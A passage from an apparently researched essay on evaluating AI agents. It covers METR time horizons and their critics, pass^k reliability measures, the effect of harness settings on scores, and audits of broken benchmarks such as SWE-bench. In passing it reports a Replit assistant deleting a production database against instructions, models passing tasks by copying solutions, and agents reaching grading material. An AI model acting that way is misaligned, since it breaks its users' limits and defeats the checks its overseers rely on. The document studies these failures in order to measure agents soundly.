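METR publishes its data and code, so others can check how much the results depend on its choices. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the formula's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates for short and long tasks but had the same shape for every model.

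The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so METR's half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI agent than its two-minute ones. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test their curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. Both versions of their curve predicted better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. Some of their horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The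 old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AI models.

The refit therefore casts little doubt on the recent horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They found that their estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). METR's chart may rank and space the models sensibly by ability while some of the human times on its axis are wrong.

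This matters more now that METR has added longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line relating difficulty to human time should continue past the 30 hours that the old suite covered. If difficulty were nearly flat between two days and a week of work, a small improvement would raise an agent's horizon from two days to a week, and a headline about week-long tasks would exaggerate the progress. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the horizon would understate progress. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, which would show either problem.

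The shape of the success curve seems to matter less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time rather than its logarithm. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude. The paper treats each horizon as a summary of one benchmark, dependent on the kind of task and the choice of human baseline, rather than as a constant for the model.

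The human times are a larger source of error. METR's calculation treats each one as exactly known, even if it comes from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable:

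- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%. METR uses only successful attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional.
- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

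If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend.

ErnestScribbler names one possible error of this kind, though the public data are not enough to confirm it or rule it out. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look too short, and the measured growth would be too slow. The analysis is recent, and AI wrote practically all of its code, so others need to check it. But its main result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, and the uncertainty about the horizons is, if anything, what one would expect from so few timings.

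A stable doubling time in the past is not enough to predict future growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

METR makes a narrower claim for the exponential trend than many forecasts that rely on it. Among models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one the data give almost no information about where the ceiling would be. This lack of information is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is not evidence that none exists.

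### Disputes about the tasks and the timings

Even if the curve fit perfectly, METR might not have chosen the right tasks or timed the right people. The most obvious weakness is in the long tasks. The Decoder's report on Opus 4.5 calls the small sample, which it puts at 14, the test's most notable limit. The suite had 170 tasks at the time, so that number can only refer to one band of task lengths. The Decoder refers readers to Shashwat Goel's critique, *How to game the METR plot* (2025). In the comments on that post, one reader argued that the interval for Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over 20, left too little data for reliable conclusions. A comment there also argues that many different success curves give the same exponential trend.

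Both comments are right. The trend uses results from many models and thousands of runs, while a new model's horizon depends mostly on a few tasks near the edge of its ability. METR has responded by adding long tasks, but timing people on them is hard. In Time Horizon 1.1, human timings existed for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the original suite. The rest had estimated times, so the part of the scale that matters most for the models of 2026 had the fewest real measurements.

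Witkin also criticises the choice of people who were timed, calling them an "exceedingly small, biased sample". Most of METR's contractors went to one of the world's top 100 universities. More importantly, they lack the background an employee brings to each task. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for a professional doing equivalent work in a familiar setting. It therefore narrows its claim, saying that people should read a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

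This effect could be large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. The example agent's four-hour horizon would then correspond to 24 minutes of such an expert's time. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts would instead raise the horizon to between five and six hours. The two figures are compatible because they refer to different people. The first is relevant to a firm comparing the agent with its own senior staff, and the second to a firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer.

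Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI agents well overall, despite the flat stretch. This is evidence against Marcus's objection to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. But Nguyen and Fithian also cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and success on tasks that involve understanding video, and a finding by Mertens and colleagues that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon is a poor way to describe how good an agent is at such work.

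The dispute over realism is also partly about how far the results extend. Witkin lists another difference from real work, which is that few of the tasks require the agent to use limited resources efficiently. METR tested whether such differences matter and found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

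METR maintains that the growth trend in time horizons generalizes across domains better than the horizon lengths do. Its follow-up study found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A four-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't show whether an agent can do four hours of accounting.

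Witkin does not accept the follow-up as independent support. In a comment at Transformer, the newsletter that published his essay, he objects that annotators guessed many of the human times, that the tasks are unrealistic in much the same way, and that AI companies are "aggressively fine-tuning" for all these benchmarks. If he is right, the errors in the different domains are related, so agreement between the domains proves little. His argument is strongest where all the tasks have automatic checks. Naam puts the horizon for 80% success on laboratories' internal work at minutes, which also suggests that horizons measured on automatically checked tasks can be far longer than those in practice.

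Outsiders cannot easily answer the charge of fine-tuning. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method works best on tasks where software can check the answer, and METR's main suite consists of such tasks. A model trained this way may really have become better at them, but its horizon would then be a poor guide to its performance on work that developers cannot train for so easily.

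METR keeps most of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only hosting companies that retain none of the data. These precautions guard against contamination, but a developer can still train on similar tasks without seeing METR's. As the title of Goel's post suggests, the shortage of long tasks makes the measure easier to exploit, because getting better at a few kinds of task can raise the horizon a lot. Developers could also do this unintentionally, since cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems are obvious things to train a programming agent on. New tasks in the same few fields would make the estimates more precise, but to remove this bias METR would have to include kinds of work that developers had not been training for.

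## Measuring reliability over repeated and longer runs

Adding new kinds of work would make the time horizon more representative, but the metric would still summarize an average success rate. A user can't tell from an average whether the agent will succeed tomorrow at a job it did today, or how much damage it will do if it fails.

### Pass@k and pass^k

The example agent succeeds on half of its attempts at four-hour tasks. It could be *all-or-nothing*, always solving half of the tasks and never solving the rest, or a *coin flip*, with an even chance on every attempt at every task. A firm could work around the all-or-nothing agent's failures by finding out which tasks it solves and giving the others to people, but this would not work for the coin-flip agent, which may fail at any task.

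Repeated runs separate these cases. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate.

| Example agent on four-hour tasks (invented) | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

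Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be equally accurate with every customer. They consider pass@k suitable for programming tasks with good tests, since the tests can identify a successful attempt. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), an industrial maintenance benchmark, uses pass^k because machinery operators can't simply try again.

To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes $c$. For each task, the estimates are

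$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The tester then averages the per-task estimates. If an agent succeeds on six of eight runs, its estimated pass^4 on that task is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

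A reported score is hard to interpret without the number of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) states that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used. When graders award partial marks, the choice of pass mark can also affect results. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks models by pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75 out of 1. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 changed the order noticeably, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two lists.

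Real agents fall between the two invented extremes. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of the tasks. This drop is often cited as a sign of unreliability, and it is one, but the figures also show that GPT-4o's chance of success was much higher on some tasks than on others. If it had been 61% on every task, GPT-4o would have passed all eight attempts only 2% of the time. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) recommend using the gap between the observed and expected rates as a diagnostic, since testers should not treat repeated runs as independent when the gap is large.

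Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way, and found that METR's data lean towards all-or-nothing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a related result by Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which agents have an even chance of passing all four of four runs is, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary time horizon. For the example agent, that would be about 100 minutes instead of four hours. It would still be four hours if the agent were all-or-nothing at every task length, and only 35 minutes if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for it.

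Someone comparing two versions of an agent can also look at individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds, then applies a paired statistical test to the tasks that gained or lost this status. An update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others leaves pass^k unchanged, but it is worse for users who depended on the broken tasks.

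### How success falls as tasks get longer

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of this, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life $h$, like a radioactive isotope, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

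$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would mean that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

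The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is $h \times \ln p / \ln 0.5$, where $h$ is the half-life. With a half-life of four hours, the 80% horizon is about 77 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the delay would be just under two years.

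Measured success rates fall more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies a factor of about three. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's formula. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 gives a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. Every model had a shape below 1, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

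Here are the three curves for the example agent, using the slope of 0.6 from the previous section for the logistic curve and a Weibull shape of 0.6:

| | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.5 min | 77 min | 4 hours | 6% |
| Logistic | 71 sec | 48 min | 4 hours | 23% |
| Weibull | 12 sec | 36 min | 4 hours | 20% |

It is hard to tell from existing data whether the logistic or the Weibull curve fits better. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted better for seven models and the Weibull for seven others. METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's standard formula.

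But the choice of curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. Ord estimates from METR's data that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long with the Weibull as with the logistic curve, a bigger gap than in the invented example. He slightly prefers the Weibull, which he finds more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

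Rare failures on easy tasks also distort the headline figure. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 50% horizon fell because removing the failures made the fitted curve steeper.

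None of these curves can show how the failure rate changes within a task, although Hamilton and Ord both read the falling failure rate that way. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The failure rate is constant within every task, but average success falls only from 45% on four-hour tasks to 25% on 16-hour ones. Someone who fitted a single curve would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task continues. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that it applies generally, and that a logistic or Weibull curve can never rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

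Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, the more often two runs of a task end the same way, the more steeply the failure rate must rise during the task. Applying this to METR's data, Zhao found no statistically clear case of a falling rate, and some evidence of a rising rate for five leading models in METR's original release. The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. On the newer suite, it disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks that people actually timed. Zhao must also assume that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. This cannot be tested with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

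If an agent's failures cluster early, an employee can check its first steps and then leave it alone, but if errors compound, the most valuable check comes late. Researchers could distinguish between these patterns by running agents repeatedly on shortened and full versions of the same tasks.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and severity

Success rates at any threshold still count all failures alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader set of criteria from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from a benchmark called GAIA, which require web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.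 (The other 24 airline tasks contained errors.) Their twelve metrics fall under four headings:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs agree. The researchers ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used.
- *Robustness* is how much of its success rate an agent keeps under small changes. They reworded each instruction in five ways, changed things like date formats and field names, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
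- *Predictability* is whether the agent's confidence, which they asked for after each task, matches its results.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breach is.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

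Results for predictability were mixed. *Calibration*, whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, improved noticeably in recent models. *Discrimination*, whether an agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A user who has to decide which results to check needs discrimination. An agent that succeeds half the time could report 50% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help anyone find its mistakes.

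The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the frequency of breaches by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A high-severity breach counts as 1 and a medium one as 0.5, so an agent with medium breaches in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.95, as one with high-severity breaches in 5%. A bank would probably not consider these agents equally safe, so the separate figures for frequency and severity are more useful than the combined score. The researchers also leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages on other measures don't obscure rare but disastrous failures.

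### Whether reliability has kept pace

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in average success brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. METR's data seem to show the opposite. In its 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the stricter measure improved about as fast.

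Much of the disagreement comes from what each measure holds fixed. If the example agent and its two predecessors have the same slope, their success rates on one-hour tasks are 50%, 65% and 77%, from oldest to newest. A user who keeps giving them one-hour tasks sees a clear improvement. A user who doubles the task length with each release, from one hour to two and then four, sees a 50% success rate every time.

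Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of average success. For consistency, they score a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect score of 1. If the next model succeeds on four of the five runs, the score drops to 0.36. An agent's consistency score can therefore fall when it starts to solve tasks it used to fail. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, although the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

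The finding still matters, because an agent that sometimes solves a task can mislead its users in a way that one that always fails cannot. But it does not show that agents fail as often as they used to on the same work. Agents have become more reliable on jobs of a fixed length as their average success has risen, at least on METR's software tasks, though they remain erratic on work near the limit of their ability. The evidence that they remain erratic is weaker than the number of metrics suggests. It comes from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a single τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of that benchmark's score.

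### Checking and retrying

People who find agents useful today reasonably reply that an unreliable agent with a good checker can be a reliable system. If tests can recognise a correct result, an agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 94% chance of producing one within four attempts, and needs fewer than two on average. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that programming assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

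Retrying helps less when an agent keeps failing the same tasks, and it doesn't help the all-or-nothing agent at all. If the example agent resembles the models in METR's data, four attempts would raise its success rate on four-hour tasks from 50% to only about 66%, assuming Zhao's model and Merlet Echavarría's ratio.

With an imperfect checker, retrying can increase the share of accepted results that are wrong. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and one in ten wrong ones. After a single attempt at each task, about 9% of either agent's accepted results are wrong. For the coin-flip agent, this share stays the same however often it retries. But the all-or-nothing agent keeps submitting wrong answers to the tasks it cannot do, and the checker may accept any of them. With up to four attempts per task, about 26% of its accepted results are wrong, if the checker's errors are independent.

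Checking also takes human time, which can cancel the saving. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are costly and hard to detect. Retrying also cannot undo some actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Checking the finished work would have been too late, so checks on such actions have to come before the agent acts.

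## Checking the test conditions and the grading behind a score

Readers of a published score can usually judge only the test, whereas a firm can inspect an agent's work before relying on it. The test conditions come first, because even a perfectly graded score is of little use to readers who will never have the system it describes.

### The conditions of the run

A model's name doesn't always show which version was tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking built from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. It reports that some companies replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that resellers could serve compressed versions of a model. An assessor therefore needs to know the exact version and the date of the run.

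The harness and its tools also need checking. In the same runs, harnesses written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on a benchmark about reproducing published research. On one set of web tasks, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so which company came out ahead could depend on the harness.

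A specialised harness does not always help, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming harnesses with METR's default ones, the simplest of which supplies little more than the basic agent loop. The companies' harnesses did not give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. No rule of thumb can correct a score for its harness, so evaluators have to run the model in both harnesses.

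Limits on time and computing are hard to compare across models. Many models have a "reasoning effort" setting, but "high" does not mean the same thing for every model. For Anthropic's models, Kapoor and colleagues set "high" to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while OpenAI does not disclose what its settings allow. Higher settings also did not reliably improve scores, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

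Runs at different settings also count as attempts. A developer that tries several settings and reports the best score has had several chances at a lucky result, even if the agent ran only once at each setting.

Outside testers can also make mistakes, and reproducing a known result is a good way to find them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, validated its set-up by reproducing the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, which may affect results on programming tasks.

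### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score compares a model's efficiency with that of people, so it isn't simply the share of games won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives these results (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

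| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

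The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

OpenAI had argued for these two settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move. The model also lost its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. OpenAI regards the official conditions as unrepresentative of real use because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in its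 products.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. The harness supplies everything a player needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions. It now plans to publish the second score alongside the standard one, with both clearly labelled, because people also want to know how a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

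Both arguments are sound, but which score to use depends on the purpose. A firm that will use Astra with OpenAI's settings should look at the 99.9%. Someone comparing Astra with a rival that has only a standard score needs the 62.7%. Even the standard harness may not be equally fair to every model, because one trained to write good notes would lose less when its reasoning disappears. Giving each model its own developer's settings would remove that handicap, but the comparison would then be between whole products.

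The published comparisons often mixed the two test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, but it got that score only with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

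Tools can also make scores harder to compare. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built small programs to read the board and search for solutions. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

### Scores against costs

Two agents with similar scores can differ greatly in price, so the fairest comparison is often a chart of score against cost, with a point for each combination of model, harness and settings. The *frontier* joins the points with the highest scores for their cost. The other points are poor value, because another combination, or a mixture of combinations, scores at least as high for the same cost or less.

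Mixtures of agents matter because a firm can divide its tasks between them. Suppose the example agent costs $40 per attempt at a four-hour task and succeeds half the time, and a cheaper agent costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. Sending a random half of the tasks to each costs an average of $25 per task and completes 40% of them. A third agent that costs $25 and succeeds 35% of the time would be worse value than this mixture, although it has a better score than the cheaper agent and a lower price than the example agent.

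On this kind of chart, Kapoor and colleagues found that expensive models were rarely good value. They ran the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.1, on eight of their nine benchmarks, and it reached the frontier on only one. They skipped the ninth because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% for about a fifth of the cost. The harness also mattered. On a set of web tasks, two combinations of model and harness scored only two percentage points apart, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

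Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, more than any other model. But a very cheap model can reach the frontier with a low score, so being on it does not necessarily mean a model performs well. A firm that needs at least 80% of its tasks done should ignore any result below 80%, however cheap. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rankings are out of date.

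Prices change quickly too. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Counting tokens avoids this problem, and by that measure Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three benchmarks instead of one. But a token from a large model usually takes more computing than one from a small model. It is best to report both the number of tokens and the price on a stated date.

Every Astra run with the Provider Adapter cost less and scored higher than every Astra run with the standard harness. Turning reasoning off did not save money with either harness, probably because a model that plans badly needs more moves. An assessor who sees only the price of a single request could easily expect savings.

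### Faults in the tasks and the tests

After the test conditions, the next thing to check is whether a pass means the agent did the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two requirements. *Task validity* means an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means the grader records a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. The paper's checklist has a part for each requirement and a third on what a benchmark's developers should report.

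They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met every reporting requirement. Some of the faults changed scores a lot:

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks designed to be impossible | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
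| WebArena | Loose text matching and an AI grader that nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault is easy to find by testing an agent that does nothing. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem, because an agent that never acts gets the same score every time. Errors can also make agents look worse, as in OSWorld, where 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked.

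The checklist recommends that developers keep agents away from the answers, write a program that solves each task to prove that it is solvable, and investigate odd results in trial runs, such as an agent failing only the easy tasks. Zhu and colleagues used it to revise a cybersecurity benchmark and removed faults that had raised scores by 33 points. But they give each item on the list equal weight, and one serious fault can matter more than all the rest. On SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, agents could score 100% without solving anything because they were not separated from the grading material. Estimating how much each fault changes the score is more useful than counting the items a benchmark satisfies.

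Some developers now assess their own benchmarks against the list and publish the results. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark on improving scientific machine-learning methods, uses a separate agent to calculate scores on data that the tested agent never sees, and another to look for cheating. The paper identifies the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. The assessment is not independent, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

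### OpenAI's two audits of SWE-bench

A benchmark can contain many faults even after experts have cleaned it up. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the revised set it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Of the 500 tasks, it selected the 138 that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

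According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark's tasks were faulty, partly because every task came from a repair that maintainers had accepted. Acceptance is good evidence that the repair was correct, but not that the tests accept other correct repairs. OpenAI's estimate seems more reliable on this point because its engineers looked for this problem.

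The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would miss many tests that accept incorrect repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair. Such errors had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the program. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This is strong evidence that developers had trained the models on part of the benchmark, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting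 scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Engineers working separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, in some cases because the tests are too strict and in others because they are too lenient.

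A score of 80.3% is therefore suspicious in itself. The best model failed only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, even on the lower count. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. But on either count, the model must also have passed more than 20 tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the solutions.

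Other findings support the audit. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate check of the whole set found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is close to this, at 23% to 25%, when tasks faulted mainly for lenient tests are excluded. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. CAIS's careful reproduction of GPT-5.4's score on this same benchmark confirmed the test conditions but could not show that the tasks were sound.

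### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

A faultless test can still check only part of what an employer wants. The pylint repair described earlier passed every test with a pattern that was probably too broad. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large software projects and found that agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as written, because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was of poor quality.

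METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) studied this on a larger scale. METR paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by AI agents, without telling them who had written each one. The agents had attempted 95 tasks using five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers could accept a change or ask for corrections, as in their normal work.

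The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline. If maintainers accepted an agent's changes on 34% of the tasks, METR would report 50%, because 34% is half of 68%.

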